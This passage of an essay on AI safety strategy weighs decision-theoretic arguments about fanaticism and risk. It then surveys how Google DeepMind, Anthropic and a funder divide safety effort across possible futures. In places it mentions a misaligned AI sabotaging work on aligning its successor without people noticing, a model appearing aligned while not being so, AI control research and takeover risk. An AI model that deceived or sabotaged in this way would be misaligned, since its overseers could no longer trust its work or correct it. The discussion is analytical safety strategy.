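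Under a reckless theory, every trade in the series is worth making. It also implies that some gambles are better than each of their possible outcomes, and that any chance of an infinite reward, however small, is better than any finite reward. A timid theory rules out one of the trades, so it sometimes rules out accepting a tiny increase in risk for an enormously larger prize. Its rankings can also depend on events in distant galaxies that nobody can affect. A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas do not recommend any of the three. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, reaches the related conclusion that no acceptable theory can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism.

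### Whose probability is tiny?

A credence of 5% or 20% in a high ceiling is far higher than the probabilities in these examples. Treating even a 1% risk as zero is a known mistake, and Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The low probability of a high ceiling therefore does not by itself make the concentration argument a Pascal's mugging.

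One person's chance of changing the outcome is much smaller than a whole programme's. In the earlier two-world example, a large research programme gained 13.2 percentage points in the high-ceiling world or 1.9 in the low-ceiling one. Weighted by credence, those gains were 2.6 and 1.5 points. If the programme takes 10,000 researcher-years and each contributes equally, one year of a person's work has about 2.6 chances in a million of preventing catastrophe in the high-ceiling world and 1.5 in the low-ceiling one. Because the low-ceiling chance is smaller, anyone who rejects the concentration argument over small chances has even more reason to reject the leverage argument for working on the low-ceiling world.

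The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry compares such work to voting, which people rarely dismiss as Pascalian even though one vote almost never decides an election. Wearing a seatbelt is another common comparison, but *Some thoughts on fanaticism* argues that people may buckle up on each drive as part of a general policy against a substantial risk, since the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. That reasoning would not justify large sacrifices for an isolated one-in-a-million chance. On this view, the case for the researcher's work depends on whether she is part of an effort large enough to matter, and a field that can reduce the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points probably is large enough.

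An improbable outcome is different from a small change in the probability of a likely one. In the example, humanity has about an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe without added effort. Someone who ignores improbable outcomes has no reason to ignore a slight increase in that 80%. The only tiny probability is the chance that the researcher personally will make the difference. *On expected utility, part 2* accepts that she probably won't, but argues that a career spent on a 1% existential risk can still be worthwhile because so much is at stake.

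The debate about fanaticism matters more for choosing between AI safety and malaria nets than for choosing which limit on machine intelligence to plan for. If saving the future is equally valuable under either limit, the planner can choose the option more likely to save it.

This changes if she thinks superintelligence could make the future astronomically better. Suppose she puts the chance of success under a high ceiling at one in a billion and keeps her other figures. A little extra effort would still do more good in the high-ceiling world if the future rescued there were about 120 million times as valuable as a low-ceiling one. Someone who imagines humanity filling many galaxies could easily think it is that much more valuable. Her reasoning would then resemble the victim's in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where the mugger exploits research on existential risk and humanity's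 long-term potential. A planner could avoid this by limiting how much v can differ between worlds, but would then be timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

### Danger that does not pass

Futures with astronomically many people may also be less likely than these calculations assume. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) criticises a calculation by Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years. Bostrom concluded that lowering extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving those ten million centuries, humanity would need to keep extinction risk to about two in a million per century or less. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15–20%.

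Thorstad develops the point in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and has the same risk of extinction, r. The expected number of further centuries is then

(1 − r)/r

which is 4 if the risk is 20% and 999 if it is 0.1%. Halving the risk in this century alone adds half a century of expected value, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing one percentage point adds only 0.05 centuries in the first case, compared with 0.5 in the second. High risk lowers the value of a rescue because whatever kills us next will probably arrive soon. If later centuries are more valuable than this one, every rescue is worth more, but the penalty for high risk becomes steeper.

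The result changes if humanity is in a short "time of perils". Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries, the same cut is worth about a tenth of one century. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only the weekend, she should do almost anything to survive it. If it lasts all year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might do better to enjoy the time she has.

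In the planner's calculation, v depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the chances of catastrophe in the two-world example, 90% under a high ceiling and 3% under a low one, recur every century. Counting this century, a rescue would gain about 1.1 centuries on average in the high-ceiling world and 33 in the low-ceiling one. A little extra effort on the high-ceiling world would then be worth only 0.026 times as much as the same effort on the low-ceiling world, down from 0.77 times. But if the danger in the high-ceiling world falls to 0.1% after this century, a rescue there gains 1,000 centuries on average, and effort on that world becomes 23 times as valuable as effort on the low-ceiling one. None of the inputs tested earlier made nearly as much difference.

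Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass soon. He thinks that greater wisdom may not come quickly and that colonies on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over Earth. He deliberately sets aside the most important possibility here, that AI itself could end the danger. An aligned superintelligence might protect people from later systems, as well as from pandemics and wars. AI near the human level would be less able to do so, and companies or terrorists could keep misusing it for centuries. Persistent danger may therefore count more heavily against focusing on low-ceiling worlds. But if people keep building new superintelligent systems that nobody controls, surviving the first one might achieve little.

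Reducing one risk is worth less when other risks are high, because other disasters would often kill the people saved. Thorstad re-examined an estimate that reducing biological risks would cost $18–50 per year of life saved. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to $7,100–20,000. A similar background risk would reduce the value of AI safety in both worlds. But if the risk were about the same in each, it would mostly narrow the gap in v between them. Thorstad also allows that some work may be worth doing for its benefits to people alive today, which don't depend on how many centuries follow.

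### When the probabilities are guesses

A planner who says 20% may have no better reason for that figure than for 10% or 40%. Wilkinson notes that people often cannot determine exact probabilities. Some philosophers therefore recommend an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

A planner doesn't need a precise credence if every credence in her range favours the same option. The large research programme achieves more by targeting the high-ceiling world if the credence in that world exceeds about 12.6%, so a planner whose range is 15–40% can choose that target. If her range is 5–40%, she needs a further rule. She might allow herself either target, since each is best for some credence in the range. Or she might judge each target by its worst case, which for both is a 40% credence in the high ceiling. Humanity's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe would then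 be 67.5% if the programme targets the high-ceiling world and 63.3% if it targets the other, so she would target the high-ceiling world.

Minimax regret doesn't use credences. The regret of a choice is the difference between what it achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same world. The planner finds the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option with the smallest one. The table shows these regrets, in percentage points, for two estimates of the chance of success under a high ceiling.

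| Chance of success if the ceiling is high | Programme's target | Regret if the ceiling is high | Regret if it is low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | High-ceiling world | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | Low-ceiling world | 13.2 | 0 | 13.2 |
| 0.1% | High-ceiling world | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.1% | Low-ceiling world | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

With a 10% chance of success, the rule favours the high-ceiling world, and if the planner can divide the programme, the best split puts about 91% of the effort there. With a 0.1% chance, the programme gains only about 0.17 points in that world, and the rule favours the low-ceiling one. The switch happens at a chance of about 1.1%. So the planner no longer needs to know how likely a high ceiling is, but she still needs to know what effort could achieve under one, and optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about that.

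She may not know that either. If she treats the 10% and 0.1% cases as separate possible worlds and adds the low-ceiling world as a third, the largest regret is again 1.9 points for the high-ceiling target and 13.2 for the low-ceiling one. The rule favours the high-ceiling target as long as her list includes the hopeful case, however unlikely she thinks it is.

When she must choose one target or the other, minimax regret in effect replaces her guess with even odds, because it gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% credence in each ceiling. It would also make Pascal pay the mugger, since he loses almost 1,000 quadrillion happy days if he refuses and the mugger was honest, but only one if he pays and the mugger was lying. To avoid this, he has to leave the mugger's story off the list of possibilities because it is too improbable, which requires a judgement about probability.

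Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts cannot agree on probabilities, such as planning long-term water supply. Analysts test a proposed plan in a computer model of many possible futures and look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. They then revise the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. They consider probabilities late in the process, when they ask whether the conditions that would make the plan fail are likely enough to worry about.

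We can apply a small version of this to the research programme. The next table shows which chances of success under a high ceiling would make the high-ceiling world the better target, if the programme raises the log-odds of success equally in both worlds.

| Credence in a high ceiling | Chance of success for which the high-ceiling world is the better target |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 10% | 14–69% |
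| 20% | 5–88% |
| 40% | 1.7–95% |

When the credence in a high ceiling is below about 7%, the low-ceiling world is always the better target for a programme of this size. Above that, the better target depends increasingly on whether success under a high ceiling is unlikely or almost impossible. A planner with a 20% credence only needs a reason to think the chance of that success is above or below 5%.

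A full analysis would vary the other inputs too, including how long the danger lasts. It would also need a model of how research and policy change the chance of catastrophe. Water planners can build their models from records of rainfall and reservoirs, but AI safety has no comparable records, so its model would be partly a guess.

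## How do laboratories, institutes and funders divide their effort?

AI companies and funders have to divide their effort without such a model. Several have published the assumptions behind their plans, and Google DeepMind has said whether it expects AI to stop at human ability. They say much less about how many people and how much money they assign to each possible future.

### Google DeepMind

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent AI from doing severe harm to humanity. They assume there is no "human ceiling", meaning AI will not stop improving at a task when it matches the best person. One reason is that AI already far outperforms the best people at some tasks. In 2024 the top chess program's rating implied an expected score of 98.8% against the strongest human player in history. AI systems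 are also becoming more general, so superhuman ability should spread to more tasks. Finally, Shah and colleagues found no principled reason why progress should stop at human level.

These reasons count against a ceiling exactly at the level of the best humans, but they give little indication of how far above that level AI can go. If AI levelled off modestly above the best people, the assumption would be true, but we would still be in a low-ceiling world.

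Google DeepMind's plan is for "Exceptional AGI", a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It also covers AI with moderately superhuman abilities, which people would oversee with help from other AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. Google DeepMind treats AI far above human level as a serious possibility, but Shah and colleagues leave the new dangers of superintelligence to future research. They also defer "goal drift", in which an AI reasons its way to new concepts while it is running and its goals change as a result.

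It justifies this with a second assumption, approximate continuity. If computing power, data and research effort increase gradually, general ability should not make large jumps. Researchers can then test their methods on each generation of AI and anticipate the next generation's problems. The plan can tolerate surprises that are rare, fairly small and confined to a few abilities. Shah and colleagues searched for reports of sudden gains and found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct on a task. The two they describe each followed a roughly tenfold increase in training computation.

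The assumption concerns the inputs to AI development and doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, conservatively estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, counting better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms. A safety plan that works for three more tenfold increases would last three years at that rate, but eighteen months if automated research raised growth to a hundredfold a year.

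Shah and colleagues consider this kind of acceleration plausible. They say AI would then have to do most of the safety research too, with each aligned system helping to align the next. Containing a misaligned system is not enough for this, they point out, because a system that may be unable to cause a disaster still has no reason to try its best at aligning its successor. People also might not notice if it sabotaged the work.

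If today's methods stop improving AI before it becomes capable of severe harm, much of the plan's research will lose its purpose, but it will also be less needed. Shah and colleagues call this failing "relatively gracefully". This is less reassuring if AI stalls later, near human level, when it is already good enough to replace people throughout the economy. They leave the gradual loss of human influence out of the plan because they think it needs its own approach, often including new norms and institutions.

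The plan therefore leaves out one of the main dangers of a low-ceiling world as well as the dangers specific to superintelligence. The dangers it covers are close to those of the middle world in the earlier three-world example, where effort made the most difference. That is an inference about the plan's effect; Google DeepMind's stated reason is that safety measures are much easier to design once people know how a dangerous ability will arise.

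In an online exchange, a critic asked whether the company had any plan for misaligned superintelligence, and said its leaders should know if it did not. One of the paper's authors, speaking personally, replied that the plan was to keep forecasting capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. The author thought the paper's defences against misalignment could scale to superintelligence, and recalled that the "novel risks" it deferred were of other kinds. The paper itself is more cautious, stating that human oversight should work for AI moderately more capable than people, "even if it would not work with superintelligence".

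Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 paper is still the best guide to the safety team's overall vision, but the team's work has changed. It used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superintelligence, and avoided the immediate priorities of Gemini, the company's main AI model. Part of the team now works on aligning current Gemini models, which Shah and Farquhar think are probably similar to the systems that will speed up AI research, so progress on one should carry over to the other. They also want to be ready if near-future Gemini models drive that research themselves. This work still prepares for a high ceiling on machine intelligence, by focusing on the systems that would build more capable ones. Other members of the team continue to study how weak overseers could train superhuman AI.

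### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the future by how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe.

| Scenario | Difficulty of safety | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms and perhaps help policymakers with structural risks |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial effort can prevent it | Identify the dangers, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful AI |
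| Pessimistic | Nobody can control AI that is broadly more capable than people | Collect evidence that safety methods fail, and persuade the world's institutions to prevent dangerous AI |

Anthropic called this a "portfolio approach", but it designed its research mainly for intermediate scenarios. In line with the leverage argument, it chose these because it thought safety research was most likely to have an outsized impact there.

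Some of the research could be useful in more than one scenario. A good test for deception would help to make AI safe in an intermediate scenario, and in a pessimistic one it might provide evidence that nobody should build more capable systems. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very powerful AI existed, so it intended to act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise.

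Anthropic did not sort these scenarios by how capable AI can become. But the pessimistic one concerns systems more capable than people, so it would be unlikely to arise if AI levelled off at human ability.

Several of the company's later documents described here develop parts of the three scenarios, but none replaces them. A 2025 post on Anthropic's alignment blog turns the response to pessimistic evidence into a procedure. Developers audit a model repeatedly during training. If they find signs of misalignment, they identify the likely cause, go back to an earlier stage and try again. They stop when the model appears well aligned. If the same failures keep returning, they also stop, change plans and explain why alignment does not seem tractable. The weakness is that a model may appear well aligned without being so, as the 2023 document had warned.

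Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, wrote in November 2025 that he thought alignment could still be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and that there were strong reasons to put substantial probability on hard cases. He was more sceptical that it would be as difficult as the deepest open problems in mathematics.

Anthropic's formal commitments are organised differently. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has separate sections for what the whole industry should do and for the company's own roadmap. The roadmap, as of May 2026, sets dated goals for security, preventing misuse, alignment and policy. In it, Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027,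 but does not sort futures by how difficult alignment might be.

The roadmap records one case in which immediate work took priority over ambitious work that might eventually protect more. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research by four and a half months to free resources for a broad set of ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated computer networks were feasible within one or two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

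In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark came closer to sorting futures by how capable AI can become. In their first future, AI's capabilities level off. In the second, AI keeps making development more efficient, but bottlenecks appear elsewhere. In the third, AI systems build their own successors. Favaro and Clark were especially uncertain how, or whether, anyone would solve alignment in that third future. They suggested, as reported in Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that other developers agreed and someone could enforce it. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

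In 2023, Anthropic discussed halting AI progress as a response to pessimistic or nearly pessimistic scenarios. By 2026, it wanted the world to be able to slow down while the difficulty of alignment was still unknown.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, can influence how the whole field divides its effort. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount.

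The policy essay that introduced "affectable worlds" says most of these grants appear to assume that alignment is tractable, or at least to matter most if it is. Coefficient Giving does not cite this as its reason. It says most of its AI teams specialise by theme and hedge across different arrival dates for transformative AI, while one team plans for arrival within a few years. "Transformative" usually means having an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, which AI might have whether its ceiling is high or low.

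Its grants only partly fit the essay's description. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research. Such research would achieve the most if alignment needs special effort and that effort can succeed. More than $70 million is for Redwood Research, known partly for its work on AI control, meaning ways to prevent harm from a model even if it is misaligned. This work could be valuable if alignment fails, at least while models are weak enough to contain. Another $68 million is for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and could help people find out which world they are in.

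Coefficient Giving does not break down its figures by ceiling or by the difficulty of alignment. The documents from Google DeepMind and Anthropic contain no comparable spending figures. *AI safety funder bulletin*, an overview of the field's funders, relies on public grants, and its author does not know the total of non-public grants. So we can't tell from these sources what share of the field's money goes to work on high-ceiling worlds.

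The division also depends on who is available to do the work. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome have no significant project devoted to them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries and better security software for AI developers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving has shifted towards finding people to fill such gaps, which takes far more staff time per dollar granted. An area may therefore receive little money even if the funder considers it important.

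### Why a field can split while its members specialise

In April 2026, an essay on AI safety strategy argued that the field needs a portfolio because no single plan would work in every plausible future. A treaty to pause AI development might be excellent in some futures, but not if the United States and China were at war. Stricter transparency rules for AI companies would help in many futures, while ways to verify a pause would be vital in some and irrelevant in others. The essay recommends that different people specialise in different strategies. It is mainly about political uncertainty, but the same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the limits of machine intelligence.

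Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 plans also depend on politics, and he weighs the cases against each other. The most favourable case is a strong international agreement to slow down, and the least favourable is a leading company with almost no will to prevent an AI takeover. Companies willing to give up some of their lead for safety fall in between, as do companies where only a small group of employees takes the danger seriously.

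The success curve alone does not explain why he would focus mainly on the middle. With his takeover risks of 7% in the best case and 75% in the worst, the curve's slopes are 0.065 and 0.19, so a push of the same size would achieve almost three times as much in the worst case. A preference for the middle also has to depend on how likely each case is and how much anyone can do in it, since a new safety method achieves little at a company where nobody will use it.

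Diminishing returns are one reason for a field to split its effort, and under the earlier assumptions the best split is in proportion to leverage. Individual researchers need not divide their time in the same proportions. Suppose that in a year an engineer can complete either ten units of security work or two of mathematical theory, while a mathematician can complete either four of security work or six of theory. Together they produce seven units of security work and four of theory if each divides the year equally between the two, but ten and six if the engineer does only security work and the mathematician only theory.

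Google DeepMind can test a safety method on Gemini, which an outside institute cannot, but an institute is freer to call for a halt. Shah and colleagues say slower research, such as mathematical theories of agents, is worth funding even though it is outside the company's main approach. MIRI now specialises in politics, and Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project promotes a verified deal between the United States and China. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says loss of control is more likely than not if the current race continues, because progress would be too fast and the AI's work too complex for people to understand.

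Specialists can also take up work that others neglect. When Hubinger wrote that alignment was still hard, a reader replied under his post that Anthropic was doing a great job and should carry on, but "the rest of us should go do something else". Hubinger agreed that the current level of investment was working for now, but he expected the problem to become substantially harder. If he is right, people who leave the field because today's models look well aligned may do so just before their work is needed.

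To direct effort toward neglected problems, an organization also needs to know what others are working on. If several companies each have good reasons to move their researchers from superintelligence to current models, the field may abandon the harder problem without anyone deciding that it should.

Having several plans also protects the field if one fails. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls Google's 2025 plan the best from any leading AI company, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of success. A second, independent plan with the same chance of success would raise the chance that at least one succeeds to 68%.

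That comparison assumes the second plan takes no resources from the first. If the two share one budget, splitting it helps only if each half-funded plan keeps more than about a 25% chance of success. The benefit also shrinks if both plans depend on the same condition, such as AI ability growing without sudden jumps.

### When a share is too little

A field that divides its effort may never put enough into the hardest case to solve it. Suppose the field can do 1,500 researcher-years of work before dangerous AI arrives, and there is a 20% chance that the problem is hard. If it is hard, 1,000 researcher-years would solve it and anything less would achieve nothing. If it is easier, all 1,500 would give an 80% chance of success, and each halving of the effort would lower that chance by eight percentage points.

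| Researcher-years on the hard case | Researcher-years on the easier case | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 64% |
| 750 | 750 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 74% |

The equal split is the worst of the three because it weakens work on the easier case without solving the hard one. The field does best by giving the hard case all the effort it requires, even though that case is unlikely.

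Nobody knows whether such a threshold exists or where it is. If the hard case might need anything from a hundred to a million researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely, every increase in effort has some chance of being enough. Under that assumption, the best plan is to put about 19% of the effort into the hard case, which gives an overall chance of success of about 64%. Someone who wants the field to concentrate on the hardest case therefore needs evidence that the field can do enough to solve it.

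The field's growth could change the answer. A funder whose commitments have grown sixfold in two years may soon be able to pay for a programme it could not previously afford, if it can find the people to run it. A pause in AI development would also allow more researcher-years of work before the deadline, although OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were far too short to add many. In 2023, Anthropic suggested halting AI progress and directing collective effort to safety research in a nearly pessimistic scenario. The field would then move from a portfolio of work to a concentrated effort once the evidence justified it. But Anthropic also said that the evidence might appear suddenly and be hard to spot, and a field that waited for it would need some people who already knew enough about the hard case to use the extra effort.
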